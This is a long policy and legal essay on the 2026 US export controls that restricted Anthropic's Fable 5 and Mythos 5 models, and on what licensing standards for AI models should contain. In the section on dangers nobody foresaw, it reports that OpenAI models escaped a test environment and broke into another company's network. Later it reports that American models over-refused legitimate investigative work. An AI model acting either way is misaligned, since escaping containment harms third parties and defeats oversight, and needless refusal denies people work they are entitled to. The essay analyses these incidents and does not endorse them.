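The June 18 letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, shows how easily questions about procedure and substance get mixed. Its signers, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, wanted to understand the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. They asked twelve questions, which fall into five groups.

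| What the questions presuppose | Questions | What the members wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| A test for imposing a restriction | 3, 5 | The facts behind the finding of unacceptable risk; whether other public models, including open ones, have the same capability; whether Commerce has judged all models by one standard |
| A standard of evidence | 4 | Which technical evaluations and adversarial tests Commerce relied on, and who took part in them |
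| A test for easing or ending a restriction | 8, 9, 10 | The specific criteria for withdrawing the licence requirement, restoring public access or granting a licence |
| Fair treatment of the developer | 6, 7, 11 | When officials first raised their concern; whether Anthropic had the facts and a chance to fix the problem; who decides on restoring access |
| Legal authority and general application | 1, 2, 12 | Which laws Commerce used; whether it followed the interagency and public notice process; whether other developers will get such letters |

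Of the twelve numbered questions, only the three about easing or ending a restriction ask for "criteria". Question 3, about imposing one, uses the regulation's phrase "unacceptable risk" without challenging it and asks for the facts behind it. Question 5 goes further, because its premise is that a capability is a weaker reason to restrict a model if many other models have it. But none of the twelve asks how capable a model must be before Commerce may act, so Lutnick could have answered them all truthfully without telling the next developer where that threshold is.

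Five Democratic senators asked about procedure and substance separately in an August 3 letter to Lutnick and other officials, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). Their fifth question was about notice, technical evidence, deadlines and appeal. In the sixth, they asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, and how officials will tell isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from capabilities that create unacceptable risk. They also wanted consistent treatment of developers whose models have comparable capabilities. An answer to the sixth question would have given a reviewer criteria to apply.

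### Agreement between supporters and opponents of licensing

People who disagree about whether the government should license AI models mostly agree that it should not do so without a known test. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible but calls the June order a "standardless export letter". He wants Congress to supply "meaningful standards and a defined process", though he doesn't propose the standards himself.

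The Atlantic Council essay makes a more specific proposal, that Commerce should first publish its criteria, including the capabilities that trigger review and the severity that separates a patchable bug from a national security emergency. Congress should then put those criteria into a statute, because a later administration can drop an executive policy as easily as this one adopted it. The essay also proposes rules on findings, deadlines and agency roles. It concedes that a statute cannot stop a future administration from misbehaving, but a statute would give a court something to enforce.

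The Center for American Progress puts more weight on procedure. It accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model and that the June action may have been legitimate. Its remedies would apply "regardless of the authority used", which is useful because officials limited GPT-5.6 without any formal order.

The Center gives two examples of abuse, and fair procedure would handle one better than the other. In the first, the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Disclosure might be enough to stop this, because few people would defend it in public. In the second, a president holds back one company's model but allows the release of a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the competitor. The president could disclose this decision and say that the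 first model is riskier, and without a criterion, a court would struggle to show that this is a pretext. A congressional override would help little in either case, since Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to defeat a veto.

Londoño comes from the opposite end of politics. He opposes any system that requires approval before release, and expects one to lead to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Yet he argues that the secret alternative is worse. He finds fault with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but says that it has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and that companies can challenge its reasoning. He wants Congress to set clear parameters limited to significant risks, with checks on the officials who apply them. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a June essay by other opponents of licensing, also calls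 for clear standards and transparent procedures under civilian control.

Some people who would rather have no vetting accept a written test as a concession. They argue that if the government is going to restrict models anyway, a written test would at least let companies know what to expect and limit the power to serious dangers. The risk for them is that a respectable test makes the power look normal, and officials then use it more often.

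Anthropic supported giving the government power to block AI models before it became the target of such a power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in any of these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

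The regulation that Lutnick used also contains the word "unacceptable" without defining it. Amodei's version is narrower, because it covers only four risks and depends on an outside assessment. But the essay doesn't explain how much risk is too much. A reviewer with only that text could reject a restriction based on a chatbot's political opinions, for example, but would have trouble judging one based on the Fable 5 jailbreak, which concerned cybersecurity.

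Anthropic has an obvious interest in mandatory testing, which costs a large laboratory relatively little and could keep smaller rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, and Sacks has accused it of trying to capture its regulators by spreading fear. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that Anthropic might even count June as a partial victory, because the government has now set a precedent for licensing. These are reasons to examine closely where Anthropic would set the computing threshold and who would do the testing. They are weak reasons to oppose a public criterion, which Londoño also wants even though he has no wish to help Anthropic.

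After the letter arrived, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. To make that argument, the company had to guess which standard Commerce had applied, and Commerce could have replied that it had applied a different one.

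### The case for leaving the decision to officials

Kessler gave the administration's fullest public defence at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on July 14. According to S&P Global, he declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce office, which tests frontier models.

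He added that State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but not necessarily is-informed letters. The odd result is that Commerce could impose the licence requirement without them, but they would have reviewed Anthropic's application if it had sought a licence.

#### Speed

The argument from speed is that an official who sees a credible warning should act first and work out the theory afterwards. A foreign intelligence service with a working attack tool can do irreversible damage to a hospital or a power grid within hours, whereas a developer can switch a model back on if the government suspended it by mistake.

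This is a good reason to postpone a hearing, but not to go without a criterion. Congress can write the criterion years before an emergency, and an official applying it need only compare the evidence with the text. Officials had some time to do so in June. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls came as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Testers could probably have put the same requests to GPT-5.5 during those hours. Where even that would take too long, the law could allow a short restriction based on preliminary evidence and require the comparison soon after.

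BIS can also act quickly in public. In November it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on the day of publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A data centre operator can check its customers against that criterion. The comparison is limited because officials had known about remote access to chips for years and could take their time drafting, but the rule does show that a published criterion can bind companies immediately.

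#### Secrecy and building to the test

Officials may not want to reveal what worries them. If the government published a rule about models that can attack a particular make of industrial controller, it would tell adversaries where to look. A developer could also study a published test and train its model to score just under the limit while keeping the dangerous ability.

Both objections are stronger against publishing the test questions than against publishing the criterion. Congress could allow restrictions on models that can break into a defended company network without human help, and let CAISI keep the test networks secret. Tech Policy Press suggests a similar split, with classified adversarial tests and a public screen, updated over time, that developers can use to learn whether they are under review.

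Building to the test is harmless if the developer removes the dangerous ability, since that is what the government wanted, but it is dangerous if the score falls and the ability stays. Testers can reduce that risk by changing the questions often, and the law can help by basing restrictions on the ability rather than the score. Some risk will remain, but a secret criterion wouldn't remove it either, because a developer that works closely with the government will learn what officials test for, even if a smaller company without that contact won't.

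#### Thresholds that age and dangers nobody foresaw

The objection about ageing thresholds draws on a long-running debate in law between rules and standards in the narrow sense. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The rule takes more work to set, but drivers and police can apply it at a glance. The standard allows for fog and ice, but drivers may not know what it requires until a court has decided some cases. A substantive standard for AI models could take either form.

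Amodei supplies some of the best evidence for waiting. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported only disclosure laws then. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to regulate, but someone could make the same argument about whatever comes next.

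A fixed score on a named benchmark would quickly go out of date, whereas a comparison with other available models would stay current as those models improve. Congress could put a broad comparative test in the statute and require Commerce to set the numbers in a public rule and revise them regularly. Speed limits work similarly, with local authorities changing the posted limits under a general law.

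Ball (2025), writing with Ketan Ramakrishnan, would regulate large developers as companies rather than set thresholds for particular models. This approach suits duties such as securing model weights or reporting accidents, but a decision to withdraw one model still needs a reason that concerns that model.

The hardest objection comes from an incident in July. As the five senators recount, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network, though nobody had told them to. A criterion written in June about how much a model helps human attackers would not have covered this, because there was no human attacker. If Commerce could act only on listed dangers, it might have been unable to respond.

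A sensible law would therefore leave room for dangers that its drafters missed. Congress could add a residual power that expires sooner and requires officials to explain the new danger in writing. This would give officials much less discretion than they have now, when they are equally free whether the danger is new or familiar. Drafters could have imagined both loss of control and narrow jailbreaks. Amodei had listed the first a month before the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic had warned at Fable 5's launch that people would find the second.

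#### Leverage over developers

Discretion also gives the government leverage over AI developers, and officials have been fairly open about this advantage. At the hearing Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler, who runs the controls, replied that a developer that ignores the path in the executive order now knows BIS can restrict its models, and mentioned the "tools at our disposal". In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who doesn't run the controls, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

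The leverage seems to work. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. A company that knew exactly what the law allowed might have conceded less. Some of these commitments probably make the public safer.

But Commerce's licensing power under ECRA isn't meant for securing cooperation with a voluntary programme. If Congress wants developers to coordinate on releases, it can openly require them to. Using the licensing power as leverage may also discourage cooperation. The Atlantic Council author warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. Any disclosure might do so when officials can restrict a model for any reason.

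The senators also warn that developers that don't know the standard may make their models refuse too much. They report that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help. They write that clear standards "will strengthen, not weaken, national security."

Kessler himself did not defend discretion as permanent. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that when Kessler was asked whether the administration would set public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." He presented the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. He also told the committee that more regulation doesn't mean more national security, so he may have had brief standards in mind. Still, if the head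 of BIS expects public standards, the dispute is mostly about when they will arrive and whether they will be binding.

### Whether export controls should reach deployed models at all

A better criterion would not satisfy people who think export controls are the wrong tool. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the warehouse to check it is still there. A model on a server has users with email addresses, who can disguise their location with cheap software. An American could also ask Fable 5 a question and forward the answer abroad.

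These weaknesses are real, but the conclusion goes too far. The developer's own servers are a very effective chokepoint, as Anthropic showed when it cut off the whole world within hours. But it could not separate foreigners from Americans. Export controls on a hosted model are therefore a good way to cut off everyone, but they work badly against only some users unless the developer already knows its customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control once they publish the weights. R Street's objection applies better to those open models than to Fable 5.

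Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue more broadly that denying access is self-defeating. They grant that a model as capable as Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. But they argue that three years of chip controls pushed China to build cheap, open models, and that model controls will push customers towards them. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, Chinese open models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The day after the June letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download and run it regardless of borders.

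The evidence is suggestive, though weaker than they make it sound. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many care about price, so the figures may be a poor guide to how banks or governments behave. Chinese models might have won that traffic by being cheap even if the United States had never restricted chips. Z.ai also cannot have built GLM-5.2 overnight in response to Lutnick, although it could choose when and how to advertise it. The political reaction is easier to document. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

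Congress could address much of this argument with a criterion requiring Commerce to find that a restriction would keep the ability away from the adversaries it names. If Chinese laboratories already offered an equivalent model, or would do so within weeks, the restriction would not meet the criterion. The sceptics would win most cases, and Commerce could still act when an American model was far ahead and its safeguards had broken down. The sceptics would lose some certainty, since foreign customers would know that access might still end in an extreme case. But a narrow, public ground for ending access should worry those customers less than the present arrangement does.

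The government would still need a criterion if the export power were abolished. Graylin and Rosenwasser want to keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home, and they cite China's mandatory security assessments as proof that review before release can coexist with fast development. If an American regulator could block releases, it would need a criterion for deciding which ones to block, and the argument over GPT-5.5 and narrow jailbreaks would recur under a different statute.

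The change of statute might make little practical difference for a public model, because the June export control took Fable 5 away from Americans too. It would matter more for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had vetted. An export control could exclude one foreign customer, but a domestic ban on release would also take the model from the American companies that were using it to find and fix their own flaws.

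## What the Constitution asks of a licensing standard

The Constitution may require Congress to include a definite criterion for granting licences. Under the First Amendment, the Supreme Court has long struck down laws that make people get a licence to speak but leave the decision to an official's judgement. If restricting an AI model counts as restricting speech, a licensing law without a definite criterion could be void, whether Congress wrote it as an export control or as a domestic rule.

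### Three cases on licences to speak

In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a law requiring a licence for expression is unconstitutional without "narrow, objective, and definite standards to guide the licensing authority". The Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth had helped lead 52 people on a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, and police arrested them for marching without a permit. A city ordinance let the City Commission refuse a permit whenever it thought that "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required it.

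Alabama's highest court tried to save the ordinance in 1967 by reading it as an even-handed traffic rule. The US Supreme Court refused to apply that reading to a 1963 decision because the city had not followed it then. The commissioner for public safety had told Shuttlesworth's representative, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." Commerce could face a similar problem if it told a court that "unacceptable risk" had always meant some narrow technical test, because the judge could ask whether officials had applied that test on June 12.

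In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner challenged a state law that required censors' approval before he could show a film. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) traces three procedural safeguards to *Freedman* and a later case: officials must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. Justice Harlan relied on *Freedman* in a separate opinion in *Shuttlesworth*. Birmingham set no deadline for deciding on a permit to march and Alabama offered no speedy appeal, so Good Friday would almost certainly have passed before anyone ruled. An appeal over an export license for an AI model could also be decided too late.

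The Supreme Court separated the two demands in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required permits for events in its parks. According to a summary on a University of Oregon course page, the ordinance covered all park activity, not just speech, and none of the grounds for refusal concerned what anyone wanted to say. The Court held unanimously that such a "content-neutral" scheme does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards. But it must still have "adequate standards to guide an official's decision" and allow effective judicial review, according to FindLaw's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*. In a passage quoted in the Taiwanese Judicial Yuan's *Thomas et al. v. Chicago Park District*, the Court explained that an official with too much discretion might favour or disfavour speech because of its content.

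A court is more likely to excuse the government from *Freedman*'s procedures than from having standards, though many critics of the June letter put procedure first. If a judge decided that a control on hacking ability has nothing to do with what a model says, Commerce might escape the burden of proof and the tight deadlines, but it would still need standards. Mark and Scher overlook this when they count clear standards among the procedural safeguards and then write that content-neutral schemes don't need those safeguards.

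### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

All three cases concern licences for expression. A city can use vague criteria when it licenses cranes without raising a free speech problem. So a developer who wants to rely on *Shuttlesworth* must first show that Commerce is licensing something closer to expression than to the operation of equipment.

#### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission for both. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that Bernstein sued and won, and that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him. It held that Snuffle's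 source code was speech because cryptographers use such code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The code was protected even though it could run on a machine. The court expressly left object code out of its holding.

By the time of the appeal, Commerce administered the encryption controls under the EAR. The Ninth Circuit also faulted the controls for giving officials boundless discretion and lacking adequate procedural safeguards. A court had therefore already accepted the *Shuttlesworth* and *Freedman* arguments against an earlier version of the regulations that Lutnick used.

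The opinion has no legal force, though, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit. The court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. A year later, the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. These cases establish that code can be speech, but they leave the government considerable power to regulate it.

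#### Weights

Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Rozenshtein argues that weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine and so are generally not speech. He acknowledges that the law may protect scientific data, such as raw seismograph readings, even when it expresses nothing to most people, but he distinguishes weights from such data because people mostly use them to run a model, not to describe the world. Mark and Scher also compare weights with object code, but they think the First Amendment probably covers the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

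The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It calls export controls "especially suspect" when the government imposes them alone and without clear and fair standards.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about a closed model like Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never meant to show anyone. The argument is somewhat weaker for a laboratory that publishes weights so other researchers can study them, but even those researchers learn mostly by running the model or analysing it with software.

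#### Outputs and access

A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection because they consist largely of words. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. He bases the second point on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media feeds. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* reads the same decision differently, noting that almost every justice doubted that using AI tools was protected speech, at least in that context.

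Other scholars are just as divided. One essay in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech" and would apply the strictest judicial test to laws restricting them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answer is not a message from one human to another, since it may name Paul as the best Beatle when nobody at the company that made it thinks so. Salib, a legal scholar, takes a middle position. He finds no protected speaker behind an AI's output but would apply the weaker protection that covers speech tools such as loudspeakers.

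Lutnick's June letter restricted the use of models as well as the transfer of their weights, so a ruling on weights alone would not settle whether the letter was valid. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on distributing weights may violate users' rights if they keep people from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its program is object code. In 2024 he thought this rarely mattered, since most people used models through the cloud and did not need the weights, but the letter cut off cloud access for foreign nationals.

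A user in Paris probably has no First Amendment claim. Anthropic or a foreign engineer living in California might have one. An American who lost access could also bring one but, like Legion, would have difficulty showing that the government caused the loss.

### Vagle's answer to the uncertainty

When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or a language model's output is speech. Thirteen months later, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) still thought it unclear whether weights are speech, but argued that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher give legislators similar advice, so that a lawsuit doesn't disrupt the system once it is in operation.

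Adding the protections is a sensible hedge. If courts later decide that weights are not speech, the law will have been somewhat more careful than it needed to be. But if Congress leaves the protections out and courts decide that weights are speech, a judge might strike down the licensing system during an emergency.

The hedge carries a risk, though, because making the government prove its case could prevent a restriction when the evidence is close, and a developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. A definite criterion hinders officials much less, because they can apply it on the first day. Vagle's approach is therefore easier to defend for standards than for the burden of proof.

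### The case for deference

The government would argue that it is controlling what a model does. Courts have often accepted this argument about software. Mark and Scher report that in 2008 an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and a federal court in Arizona let the indictment stand. A content-neutral rule has to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", meaning it must be substantially related to an important government interest. Protecting power grids from attack would easily qualify as an important interest.

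A rule that restricts speech because of its subject must pass "strict scrutiny", which means it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Speech and conduct are hard to separate in AI models, because the dangerous act may itself consist of text. Mark and Scher treat tests for power-seeking or scheming as aimed at conduct, but expect that filtering out instructions for biological weapons may count as regulating content. The June controls ended after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks certain answers for both Americans and foreigners. A judge might see that as officials pressing a company to filter text by topic.

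Under strict scrutiny, the comparison with other models would become a constitutional issue, because a narrowly tailored rule cannot restrict much more speech than it needs to or leave the same danger unregulated elsewhere. A licence requirement for every use of Fable 5 looks too broad. It also looks too narrow if GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws and stays available.

A restriction on information can fail once the information is available elsewhere. In 1979 a federal court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, a rare example of a court blocking publication on security grounds. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject.

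National security claims still give the government an advantage in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, by contrast, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing because it had not shown "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Court also rejected TikTok's First Amendment claim, as Collins notes in *Eight free expression cases pending on SCOTUS docket*. Cremean expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports.

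These precedents help the government most on how much danger it has to show. They help less on how much discretion officials may have, because Congress itself wrote the prohibitions in *Holder* and the TikTok case, and the TikTok statute named the app. Neither case addressed whether an official may license speech on an undefined ground.

### Major questions and nondelegation

A developer could also challenge a licensing system without a free-speech claim, by arguing that Congress did not properly delegate the licensing power. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. Two doctrines on delegated power could limit federal regulation of closed models too.

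The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow the agency to restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system for approving AI models, and they believe no existing agency has the necessary authority.

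Commerce would reply that Congress gave it express power over emerging technology and that a letter about two models did not restructure anything. That is a decent defence of a single letter, but it would be much weaker if every leading developer had to wait for clearance before a release, because a law about exports does not plainly create a clearance system of that kind.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) may help developers less than they expect. The Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. But it based this on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from most of the APA.

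To satisfy the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to state plainly that Commerce may restrict the release or use of AI models. The House's Remote Access Security Act would come close to doing so for remote use. But Congress can state just as plainly that an official has unlimited discretion, so the doctrine alone would not produce a substantive standard.

The nondelegation doctrine limits the discretion a statute can grant, because Congress may not give away its power to make law. In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that a statute must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever carries it out. This requirement is easy to meet, and the Court has hardly ever struck down a statute for failing to meet it. The House bill's reference to uses that "could pose a serious risk" to national security would probably be enough.

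The licensing cases require a far more specific standard. Birmingham's parade permit ordinance listed safety, peace and good order among the grounds for refusal. That list was about as informative as "unacceptable risk", and the Supreme Court held that it was not enough.

### Drafting for a court challenge

Congress would therefore be safest drafting the statute as if the licensing cases apply. The statute would name the kind of model it covers and state whether Commerce may restrict weights, remote use or both, so that Commerce's authority doesn't depend on a stretched reading of "export". It would leave out research papers and human-readable source code, where *Bernstein* and *Junger* give challengers their best arguments. It would also keep the current exceptions for published software and informational materials, which according to the Harvard Law Review essay codify First Amendment values.

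The standard should base restrictions on what a model enables someone to do, such as breaking into a defended network, and should bar restrictions based on the opinions the model expresses. This gives the government its best argument that the law is content-neutral. If that argument fails, requiring a comparison with other available models would help the law pass strict scrutiny.

Congress should also write the test as a limit on Commerce. In *Shuttlesworth* the justices contrasted Birmingham's ordinance with a New Hampshire parade law they had upheld earlier. That law listed no criteria, but the state's court had read it to guarantee a permit to anyone who applied, subject to conditions on time, place and manner. An AI statute could similarly require Commerce to grant a licence unless it finds that the listed grounds for denial exist. The military intelligence rule instead sets a presumption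 of denial. A duty to grant licences would also give developers a legal entitlement, and Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what that entitlement covers and when it begins.

The statute should also include *Freedman*'s safeguards, because a court might not find the control content-neutral. Congress would have to create a right to prompt judicial review, since section 4821 now blocks the usual right to review.

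If Commerce sets the technical thresholds by public rule, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a second White House review can take up to 90 more. The total can reach eight months, not including drafting. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from both White House reviews.

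The statute should put its controls on weights and on use in separate provisions and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. The control on weights is more likely to survive a challenge, and it would then stay in place even if users who had lost access sued and overturned the control on use.

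## Choosing which models are covered and what capability is dangerous

A criterion definite enough to satisfy a court has to specify which models officials examine and what a model must be able to do before Commerce may restrict it. The first test should be easy to apply, and it is better for it to lead officials to examine a few harmless models than to miss a dangerous one. Mistakes in the second test are more serious, because they either take a harmless product away from its users or leave a dangerous one on sale.

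### Training compute

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered models based on the computing power used to train them. BIS added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The licence requirement was worldwide, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). An exception let American and allied companies keep weights in secure facilities abroad, though not in China or other embargoed countries. The rule did not cover published weights of any size, or closed models less powerful than the best open one.

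A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

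This model is just over the threshold. If it were trained on 41 trillion tokens, training would take 0.98 × 10^26 operations and the rule would not cover it, though hardly anyone could tell the two models apart by using them.

Any numerical threshold has near misses like this one. Training compute can also be a poor guide to ability, which is a bigger problem. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would reach about 1.3 × 10^25 on the same text, an eighth of the threshold. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large model's abilities without adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total.

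A model's ability can also grow after the main training run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gives two examples in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI normally capped models at 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it could compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and all six every time without it, so a user who pays for more tokens gets better hacking performance from the same weights. AISI also tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one completed an attack simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete. A compute gate would almost certainly have treated the two versions alike. It would also have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, since they are the same underlying model.

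BIS claimed only that compute was a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine, because developers and officials can agree on the number without running a dangerous test, and they know it early enough to plan an examination before release. But it is not a good reason to restrict a model, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations can still be bad at hacking.

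#### What became of the Diffusion Rule

The rule's controls on models were due to apply from May 15, 2025. Days before, Commerce announced that it would scrap the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, written shortly afterwards, notes that a Federal Register notice formalising the rescission was still to come. Some accounts describe the announcement, less exactly, as a rescission.

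The announcement ended the rule as a policy but did not repeal it, since an agency has to publish a notice to remove an entry from its regulations. Without that notice, 4E091 would remain in the regulations but go unenforced. Lutnick did not cite it in June 2026, which suggests that Commerce no longer considered it in effect. It would have been little use to him anyway, because it controlled copies of the weights and he was mainly targeting remote use.

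### Spending and revenue

Recent bills add the developer's size to the gate. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in a draft dated July 22, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one gap in the compute measure. The bill then sorts developers by their finances over the previous 36 months:

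| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer would have to meet both thresholds to enter a tier. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The bill's licensed outside assessors would examine very large developers.

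These tiers make sense for duties that need staff and money. They are poorly suited to export controls, because a model's value to a foreign intelligence service does not depend on its developer's revenue. A laboratory that raised $4 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not count as large under the bill, however dangerous its model was. The revenue figure also includes affiliates and is not limited to AI, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would meet the revenue part of the test because of the chain's sales.

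Congress could still take developers' size into account by giving small developers more time or free testing once their models are covered, without exempting those models.

### Classified benchmarks

Executive Order 14409 uses classified tests to measure a model's cyber abilities directly instead of relying on proxies. Whether a model is covered would therefore depend on how good it is at hacking, regardless of its size or training cost.

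The approach has two weaknesses even if the tests are excellent. It covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be examined. Developers also cannot tell in advance whether their models are covered. IAPS, a policy research group, noted soon after the order was issued that the order did not specify which factors would set the threshold.

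A better rule for choosing which models to examine would use both compute and ability. Congress could require an examination of any model trained with more than a published amount of compute, including all later training, and of any model trained with less compute that scores about as well on a public screening test. The screening test would catch distilled or unusually efficient models. Developers could apply both criteria themselves, and a mistake would usually lead to an examination and some delay.

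### Describing the dangerous ability

Legislators tend to describe danger by the harm a model could cause, and AI companies by what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the Act, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

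OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $3 billion of data and equipment would be a catastrophe under the bill but far too small to meet OpenAI's definition.

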